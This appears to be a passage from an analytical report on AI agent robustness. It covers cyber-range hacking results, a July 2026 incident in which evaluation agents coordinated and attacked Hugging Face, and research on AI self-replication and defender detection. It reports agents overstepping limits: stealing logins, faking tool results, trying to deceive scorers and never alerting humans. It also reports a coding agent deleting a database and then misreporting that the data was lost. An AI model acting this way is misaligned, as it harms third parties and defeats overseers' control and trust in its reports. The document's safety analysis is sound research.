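AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security, and AISI didn't plant a route for the agent to find. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

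Two models did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) give the details:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
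| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

(An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

An agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all of twelve runs about one time in twenty, so twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove near-perfect reliability. But an agent with a success rate of 60%, the newer Mythos Preview's rate on the easier range, would do so only about one time in 460.

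The agents' behavior also suggests that they had become better at adapting. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. The agents worked this way for many hours without a person to catch their mistakes, which weakens the idea that attacks need human operators to recover from errors.

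The goal made this easier, however, because the agents had to obtain one specific piece of login data. The GTG-1002 operators also had to decide which stolen information was worth having, and an agent that judges this badly gets no error message.

A setup mistake also helped the agents by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no logins. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker were already partly inside (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results therefore provide little evidence of how reliably the models could break in from outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

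### Robustness or a forgiving environment

People who have studied these results disagree mainly about how much they imply for real networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advised AISI on Zero Energy, as cautioning that the results aren't proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security team, so nobody investigated the agents' failed attempts or shut them out. On a live network, a failed attempt could alert someone, so trying again would carry a risk that it didn't carry in the test.

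Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides the best evidence for this caution, because it tested evasion separately from other skills. The results, for short tasks on single skills, were:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at attacking networks but no better at evasion. Irregular also found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results on Zero Energy, because the two organizations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened".

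There are also good reasons to think the ranges understate the danger. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security notes that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Real networks also aren't always harder than the simulated one. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

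GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although it had averaged 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks. An agent that succeeds at 94% of steps finishes a 32-step chain only about 14% of the time, so a model can be good at the individual steps of an attack and still rarely complete one. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

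The Zero Energy results are good evidence that the two Astra models can recover from their own errors and get past unfamiliar obstacles. They also show that the models can succeed repeatedly, but only on one network that stays the same from run to run. Unlike Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks, AISI's runs don't test how the models would cope with a changed condition. They also don't test how the models would cope with defenders who respond to them.

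Two other differences from real attacks affect how far the results apply. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so people using the public versions would find it harder to get the same results. That protection may not last, because Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach a comparable level during 2027. A complete real operation can also take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, compared with 20 hours for The Last Ones.

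Testing against active defenders would help to settle the question. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that such tests are probably now needed, because models have become too capable for simpler settings. They add that these tests are much more complex to build and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are. The next version of Zero Energy will at least test breaking in separately from moving around inside, by starting some runs outside the network and others with access already gained.

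## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under evaluation

AISI's agents attacked simulated networks built for that purpose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another way to pass.

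The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 trajectories, including the agents' written reasoning.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

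The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said that other methods would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved using the named weakness, which they had not intended.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It had switched off the safeguards its public models have so it could measure the agents' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

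Agents had misused the package store before. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed. Four days later, another agent couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided not to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI then blocked the methods it had discovered and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. By 8 July, agents in the new runs had found that they could write messages in the names of folders instead.

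An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board that evening. It had worked out that its task was impossible because the program it was attacking discarded the output the agent needed, and it asked other agents for help. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

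| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Agents on the board work out how to calculate the flag for any task |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face logins and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
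| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

The agents got in by combining login details exposed online with software weaknesses they found along the way. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs.

About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

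### An obstacle that did not exist

Two days before the attack, the agents could already calculate their flags, so they had no obvious need to attack Hugging Face. They continued because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their trajectories for how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI hadn't set up this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the calculated flag.

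The agents spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. They tried to swap the programs they were attacking for easier ones, falsify the records of their runs and interfere with the scoring. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues therefore think the main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. They used a language model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate because a record of an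 earlier run could help with both.

Fortune (2026) describes the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do. Both descriptions fit agents trying to pass a test and using Hugging Face as a source of information.

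The agents made a mistake similar to the one in Vending-Bench, where agents misread a delivery date and acted on the misunderstanding for weeks. This false belief was harder to correct because an agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't learn whether the scorer accepted its flag. Some agents tried to get around this by leaving behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the scorer's command, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents using the board ever learned the check didn't exist.

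### Individual skill, shared fixes and many attempts

Some individual agents recovered well. One group had stored a modified program in the package store and made one agent responsible for it. When the file disappeared and the responsible agent didn't answer, another agent tested its own copy, looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown for objections, and then uploaded the copy. The responsible agent later thanked it.

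Some agents misdiagnosed their problems. When agents began to lose access on 13 July, one saw an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another recognized that its login no longer worked and told the other agents on the board to stop trying it. When their containers (the isolated environments they ran in) sometimes restarted, agents first blamed a lack of memory, but they dropped the idea after others reported restarts without heavy memory use. Later, one agent predicted a wave of restarts from very little data and persuaded others to rush their plans, but no wave came at that time.

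Solutions spread much faster when agents shared them. After one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files and another published instructions, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%. A technique for faking tool results, which made a trajectory differ from what had happened, spread in a similar way. At least three agents had managed this before the version that caught on, but none of them seems to have published easy instructions. By 13 July at least 96 trajectories contained faked results, all of them small tests.

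The early discoveries suggest that several agents could solve this problem alone. But without sharing, each agent would have had to solve it for itself, and most might never have done so.

Because there were many agents, they could also take risks that would be foolish for a single agent, since the rest of the group could learn from a fatal mistake. One agent volunteered to force a restart, although this could end its run permanently. It never reported back, and within minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. For such experiments, coordinators deliberately recruited agents that had little budget left, and sometimes pressured them to go through with it.

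The group was less robust against errors that its members shared. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The notes saved the new agent from having to inspect some of the source code. But PHASEONE10841 also told it, wrongly, that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags. The new agent became one of the board's main coordinators and directed much of the work on deceiving the scorer. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, 9 agents had received assignments that originated with it. Hundreds of agents accepted the false assumption about the scorer, whereas SWE-Residual showed a single agent accepting another's unfinished work.

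Coordination also caused failures. Agents overwrote one another's files, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents on the board then adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message, but at least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

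The agents' individual skill, their sharing and the number of agents all contributed, but nobody knows how much each mattered. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. A proper test would compare the group with equally capable agents that had the same budgets but couldn't communicate, and no such comparison exists.

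The sudden stop on 12 July doesn't clearly show how well the group could cope with losing its leaders. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone, and activity fell sharply. But the decline could also have happened because many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, or because the attack hadn't produced much useful information about the scorer.

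### Limits of the evidence

The trajectories come almost entirely from agents that used the board. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the 90% participation rate doesn't show how often agents in general would attack a company when blocked. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for the board, and some agents with impossible tasks may have given up.

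Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run experiments on the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

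OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and could remove confidential information, including some details of how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say the removals didn't affect their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's normal safeguards would have prevented the attack, though they think the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

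The evidence for the basic facts is stronger than the evidence on motives and the value of teamwork, which depends much more on a language model's interpretation. The messages still exist, the investigators could trace almost all of a random sample of them to particular agents, and OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare their own logs.

### What a blocked agent can do

An agent that can't complete its task as planned has roughly five options:

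| Option | When it is reasonable | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault may be temporary | One agent waited for a service to recover after losing access |
| Find a permitted alternative | The instructions leave another route open | Some agents kept looking for the intended solution, which many tasks didn't have |
| Ask | Someone with authority can answer | Agents asked one another, but none alerted a person |
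| Stop and report | No permitted route is left | Unknown, because the data cover only agents that used the board |
| Exceed its authority | Only if someone with the right to do so extends that authority | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face |

The agents often knew they were exceeding their authority. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting any of Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen logins.

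Wijk and colleagues searched all the trajectories and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person. One dismissed the idea because reporting wasn't its task, and another noted that there was no user to tell. Some agents treated the board as the authority instead. One that had access to somebody's email account asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the email was never sent. The objection apparently came from the agent that had found the Hugging Face logins.

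Similar behavior has occurred in other settings. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with live internet access, so at most 16% of those runs contained one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases in which agents failed the people using them, and in 261 of these the agent did more than the user had asked. Neither figure shows how often this happens in ordinary use, because AISI was testing hacking skills and the 695 cases are all failures.

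An agent that oversteps can also make recovery harder for people. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored. If he had believed it, he would have lost the data permanently. This is only one user's account, but it shows why people need to check an agent's reports of damage as much as its reports of success.

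### Unsafe reactions to harmless errors

ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so it may encourage them to treat every barrier as something to break. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on ordinary requests, such as summarizing a file or analyzing data from a web page. The researchers introduced a harmless error, such as a missing file or page, a lack of permission, or a website that temporarily refused further requests. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk.

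The errors seem to have caused most of this. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method found only one behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps, and those with unsafe behavior were longer than the others. An agent that explores more has more chances to solve the problem and to do something unsafe. Stopping agents after a fixed number of steps prevented some unsafe behavior, but a preliminary analysis found that it also prevented a lot of useful work.

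During the preparations, a GPT-5.2 agent had to read a text file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent searched for other versions of the address and then read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known AI safety test with requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

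The 65% figure should be read with some caution because the definition of unsafe behavior is broad. It includes searching extensively for another copy of a missing web file, which many users would welcome, and advising the user to loosen a file's permissions. More than half of the main runs with GPT-5 involved a missing web page, so that situation strongly influences the average.

The harness also mattered. GPT-5 searched this widely in 83 of 120 missing-page runs with one harness and in none of 120 with another. On ShellBench, however, the choice of harness barely changed the average score. A harness can therefore affect what an agent does when it is blocked much more than how often it succeeds, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

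Agents mentioned only about half of the riskier behaviors in their final reports. They left out 41% even of those they had carried out successfully. *AgentS4D* (2026) reports 818 unsafe runs in which the delivered result showed no sign of a problem. Agents completed the task in 810 of them, so a test that looked only at the result would count nearly all of them as successes.

### Why training could favor overstepping

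Developers train agents partly by rewarding completed tasks. If a completed task earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an agent given an impossible task gets nothing for retrying, asking or stopping. A forbidden workaround that fools the scorer with probability p earns p points on average, so training favors it even if p is small.

Two changes could remove this incentive. Developers could subtract c points when they catch a violation, which happens with probability q, and they could give s points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Overstepping then pays only if

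p − q × c > s

If nobody monitors the run, q is zero, and if the agent gets no reward for reporting that the task is impossible, s is zero too. When both are zero, the agent has a reason to try anything that might work.

This argument is simplified, but OpenAI's account partly fits it. Its training runs in May included tasks that were impossible by accident, and it trained the July research agents while the improvised message board and internet access were available. One lesson in its report is that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, the pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. None of this proves that training rewarded the workarounds. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another so readily.

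Rewarding agents for stopping may also lead them to give up on solvable tasks. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 often responded that it couldn't determine an answer, even though the instructions stated that one existed. Developers therefore need some tasks they know are impossible and others that only look impossible, but ExploitGym shows that they don't always know whether a task can be solved.

Giving agents a way to ask for help may be easier. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents that faced barriers they had no legitimate way to remove. Every unsafe request the researchers detected, such as guessing an administrator's password or tampering with the tests, came after the agent had seen enough evidence that it was blocked. Across 4,271 pairs of runs, a tool for handing the task to a person reduced the share of runs with such requests from 3.89% to 0.68%.

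These rates are far below the 65% that Jha and colleagues found, partly because the study counted a narrower set of behaviors. Still, the reduction suggests that many agents overstep because they see no other way to end a task they can't complete. It is less clear whether such a tool would have stopped the July agents, since very few of them considered alerting a person, and those that did never looked for a way to do it.

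Persistence features in a harness can make an agent's behavior riskier. Jha and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 with and without a mode that prompts the agent to continue until it reaches its goal. They counted 52 risky behaviors in 40 runs with the mode and 39 in 40 runs without it. In one run, the agent was looking for a file that had never existed. It found that the network was blocking its request, stopped, and wrote down what it had learned. The mode then prompted it to continue, and it got around the block. It also saved instructions for doing so in its memory, where later agents could find them, and didn't mention this in its report.

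### Adapting within limits

An agent can get better at getting past obstacles without getting better at judging which ones it is allowed to get past. If a folder is read-only, the agent can save its files elsewhere or change the folder's permissions. Either may complete the task, and either shows that the agent noticed and diagnosed the problem. Whether changing the permissions is acceptable depends on why someone made the folder read-only, and the error message doesn't include that reason.

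When GPT-5 lacked permission to read a file in experiments by Jha and colleagues, it tried to change the access settings in 7 of 18 runs in one harness. The researchers count this as unsafe, but that is debatable because they had let the agent use administrator rights without a password, and a user who does that might expect the agent to use them. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) takes the stricter view that an agent should stay within its assigned role even if nothing technical stops it from going further. That view also fits the early notes in OpenAI's package store. Agents wrote them with ordinary access and without exploiting any weakness, but OpenAI had provided that access for installing packages.

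Conditions that require an agent to adapt can also lead it to overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists a changed technical environment among the situations in which agents exceed what their users have authorized. Singh and colleagues deliberately created such changes and measured whether agents could still finish the task. Testing judgment as well would require tasks in which the only method that still works is forbidden, and scoring that counts stopping as a success.

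Sometimes an agent breaks a limit because it no longer has access to it. Long runs can exceed what a model can take in at once, so harnesses replace earlier parts with a summary. In one test in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent was told to use only one organization's resources and to report the task as blocked if that didn't work. The summary omitted these instructions, and the agent then fetched a file from outside the organization's resources. A harness could prevent this by always keeping the user's limits in the model's context. That wouldn't have been enough in July, because many of the agents discussed the limits at length and broke them anyway.

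The problem doesn't seem to go away as models become more capable. Jha and colleagues tracked 13 kinds of unsafe behavior across four generations of GPT models and three sizes of GPT-5.4. Five of them, including searching outside the task and getting around access limits, became steadily more common as capability rose. The evidence is limited, because they ran far fewer tests on most models than on GPT-5. In the small test of Claude Opus 4.8, it was much less likely than other models to misreport what it had done, but it was more capable and creative at getting around obstacles.

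## Self-replication and other threats made of many steps

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. Agents that copied themselves to other computers and kept the copies running would be much harder to stop. Researchers call this self-replication, or rogue replication when no person controls it. Self-replication is a good test of the idea that the worst threats depend on robustness, because a replicating agent would have to succeed at many different tasks while people tried to shut it down.

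### The stages of replication

METR described rogue replication as a distinct threat in 2024. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defines it as the ability to acquire the resources an AI system needs to operate independently of humans, maintain them, and evade attempts to shut them down. AISI's RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from 2025, divides the problem into four stages:

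| Stage | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Obtain weights | Get the files of numbers that make up the model |
| Obtain computing power | Get money and machines, for example by passing a financial service's identity check or buying from a cloud provider |
| Replicate | Get a working copy running on the new machine |
| Persist | Keep its access to that machine |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were best at getting money and computing power but struggled to replicate and persist.

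AISI still thought these models were unlikely to replicate in the real world. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and a real agent would have to complete several of those tasks in a row without anyone noticing.

An average success rate of 60% per stage is also a poor guide to how often an agent completes the whole sequence. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages completes all four 13% of the time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at two stages and 30% at the other two has the same average but completes all four only 7% of the time.

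METR reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's models. Its worst-case estimate was a 50% time horizon of about 13.5 hours by April 2026, with an 80% horizon about a quarter as long. METR expected an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators to need much more reliability than that. It also noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

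By May 2026, METR's rough estimate for another company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, had exceeded that worst case, which weakens the first part of this argument. The argument about messy real-world tasks doesn't depend on that forecast.

### From break-in to working copy

A more recent test combined several stages in one run. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, placed agents in a network with a deliberately vulnerable server. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its harness to the server, and get the copy to answer requests. The researchers, from the safety organization Palisade Research, tested three generations of Claude Opus. The table shows the share of runs that reached each point, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

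| Model | Gained full control of the server | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

All three models nearly always broke in, so better hacking can't explain the rise from 6% to 81%. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the files. Opus 4.5 mostly solved that problem, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started answered. Counting only the runs that reached each stage, its success rate averaged about 73% across the four stages, but that one weak stage held its overall rate to 16%.

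OpenAI's models improved later. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. These Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight Qwen model rather than themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. The researchers had already put the Qwen model on the first machine, so the test skipped the stage of obtaining weights. Some Qwen models did copy themselves, Qwen3.6-27B in 33% of runs and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%.

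The Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent. Air and colleagues say that failures after that handoff typically came from a full context or a transfer timing out, not from limits on the model's capability. That seems too generous, because an agent that can't get past a timeout lacks a skill that real replication would require, even if a better harness could supply it.

In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploited a different weakness at each step, and needed no human help after the first instruction. This shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not that it would usually work. If each copy had a one in three chance of success, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

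The targets were also easy. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the usual defenses, and the agents knew which server to attack. A real target would need graphics processors powerful enough to run the copy, and Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the internet would probably be the main bottleneck. They didn't test whether a copy could survive attempts to remove it, so the experiment provides little evidence about persistence, one of the two stages AISI had found hardest.

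However, an agent may be able to avoid a stage it can't complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, says that models can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. An agent would avoid those checks if it broke into a server instead.

Earlier evidence was mixed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies on it conflicted. It counted RepliBench as evidence against autonomous replication and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) as evidence for it. According to Air and colleagues, an agent in Pan and colleagues' study copied itself in 70%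 of attempts, but it had access to the target machine from the start.

The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only models up to mid-2025, so its rating doesn't reflect the newer models' results. Its criticism about realism still applies. Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. Nobody should release a replicating agent on the internet to see whether it survives, so some of this uncertainty will probably remain.

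### What a failed attempt costs

In most of these tests, as on AISI's cyber ranges, failures had little consequence for the agents. A simple model shows how much changes when defenders can notice failures.

Suppose an agent has to pass a stage and can keep trying until defenders detect it. Each attempt succeeds with probability s. Defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d, and detection ends the whole operation. Every attempt then has one of three outcomes:

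- The agent succeeds, with probability s.
- It fails and defenders detect it, with probability d(1 − s).
- It fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − d)(1 − s), and tries again.

An unnoticed failure leaves the agent where it was. Only the other two outcomes can end the stage, so the probability that the agent passes before defenders detect it is

s / (s + d(1 − s))

If there are several stages, all equally hard, the probability of passing them all is this fraction raised to the number of stages. The following numbers for six stages are purely illustrative:

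| Success per attempt | No failures detected (d = 0) | 10% detected | 50% detected | All detected (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 100% | 13% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| s = 0.5 | 100% | 56% | 9% | 2% |
| s = 0.9 | 100% | 94% | 72% | 53% |

When defenders detect nothing, even a weak agent gets through eventually, so peak skill is enough. When they detect every failure, the agent has to pass each stage on its first attempt, which requires robustness. An agent that passes a stage on 90% of attempts does no better in the first column than one that passes on half, but it is eight times as likely to get through when defenders detect half of all failures. A test that allows unlimited retries without penalty can therefore miss the difference that matters most on a defended network.

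RepliBench reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, where pass@10 is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on only 7% of them would reach a pass@10 of 50%. Outside the benchmark, an agent may get fewer attempts. A financial service, for example, is unlikely to let a customer try an identity check ten times.

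The formula is too favorable to the agent in one respect, because successful actions can also reveal it to defenders. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved in the Palisade study, compared its test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks defenders would almost certainly notice an agent that sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it broke into another machine.

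If defenders detect a successful stage with probability c, the chance of passing that stage unnoticed is the chance of passing it multiplied by (1 − c). With c at 10%, even an agent that never made a mistake would get through six stages unnoticed only 53% of the time. Better error recovery wouldn't raise that limit, but better evasion would. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra found no improvement in evasion.

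O'Reilly's objection is strongest for an ordinary office network. Air and colleagues point out that a server that can run a large model is more likely to belong to an organization that regularly moves such files. They add that the transfers in their tests followed no fixed pattern, and that smaller models need less space.

Defenders may also react too slowly. Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report cited by Air and colleagues. That figure covers ordinary attackers, who may be trying harder to stay hidden. Hugging Face shut out its attackers within about two days. Even two days would leave time for dozens of copies, and by then shutting down one machine would no longer stop the operation.

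### Many copies

An agent doesn't need to be reliable if there are enough independent copies of it. In the table, a single agent with s = 0.5 and d = 0.5 has a 9% chance of passing all six stages. The chance that at least one of 20 such agents passes them all is

1 − (1 − 0.088)^20 = 84%

This assumes that catching one agent doesn't help defenders catch the others. If the first detection instead alerts all the defenders, and the agents try one after another, the chance of success falls back to 9%, because the first agent either finishes or ends the attempt for everyone. Trying all at once is far worse for the agents. Each has a 25% chance of a detected failure on its first attempt, so defenders have a 99.7% chance of catching at least one of the 20 immediately.

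Running many copies of a model therefore helps most against separate organizations that don't share warnings. It helps less if the copies have the same weaknesses, and not at all if one stage stops every copy. The repeated failures on ShellBench suggest that some obstacles do stop every copy. Communication can partly make up for shared weaknesses, since the agents in the July attack spread solutions that few of them had found alone.

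Self-replication also changes what counts as success. The population can grow even if most attempts fail, provided that each copy produces more than one new copy on average before defenders remove it. If a copy keeps trying until defenders detect one of its failures, the average number of new copies is

s / (d(1 − s))

For an agent that succeeds in a third of its attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did on Palisade's easy server, this number is more than one whenever defenders detect fewer than half of the failures. For an agent that succeeds 6% of the time, as Opus 4 did, defenders would have to miss about 94% of the failures for it to exceed one. These figures are again illustrations, because success rates on real servers would be lower and suitable servers are limited. The formula also leaves out successful copies that defenders notice.

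Still, this is the best argument against the view that replication requires robustness. A population of unreliable copies can survive if defenders remove them too slowly. That view is more convincing for the first few copies, when a single detection could end the whole attempt, and for a population that defenders are actively hunting.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that copies better at avoiding detection or earning money would outcompete the rest, and that the remaining barriers could fall within a few generations of models. Such selection is possible, but only if the copies differ. Exact copies have the same weights, so at first they would differ only in things like their notes, software settings and location. The population would also have to survive long enough for selection to matter.

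### Who would start it

A model that can replicate itself may have no tendency to do so. By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence that models try it spontaneously. In a study that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the tested models attempted it, but the researchers had given them access to a group of servers and put them under operational pressure.

A person could also start self-replication deliberately, as the Palisade researchers did. Criminals or governments could use replicating agents to spy on a network or to return to it after defenders had removed them. The agents would not need to be as robust, because people can choose the targets, pay for the first machines and restart a failed copy, much as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign supervised Claude. The open-weight models that completed the test are free to download, and the smaller ones run on hardware that costs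 $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Their refusals offer limited protection. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of the runs in the first test, but refusals were inconsistent, and people can remove a downloaded model's safety training.

Two AI companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies even as models' measured ability to replicate was rising. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed it from the capabilities that trigger its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

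### Which threats need robustness

Replication is only one of the ways in which AI could contribute to serious harm. Threats differ in how many things have to go right, what a failure costs, and who can put it right:

| Threat | Successes needed | Who can recover from failures | Cost of a failed attempt | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue replication | Many, and then continued survival | Only the agents | High if defenders are watching | Robustness, or many copies and slow defenders |
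| Finding a vulnerability in a program | One | Nobody has to | Some computing time | Peak skill |
| Theft or release of a dangerous model's weights | One | The thieves, if the theft fails | Low for an accidental release, high for a theft | A single lapse in security |
| AI help with dangerous laboratory work | Many | The person doing the work | Time and materials | The model's advice and the person's skill |
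| Sabotage inside an AI company | Possibly one | Only the agent | High if anyone notices | Evading detection |

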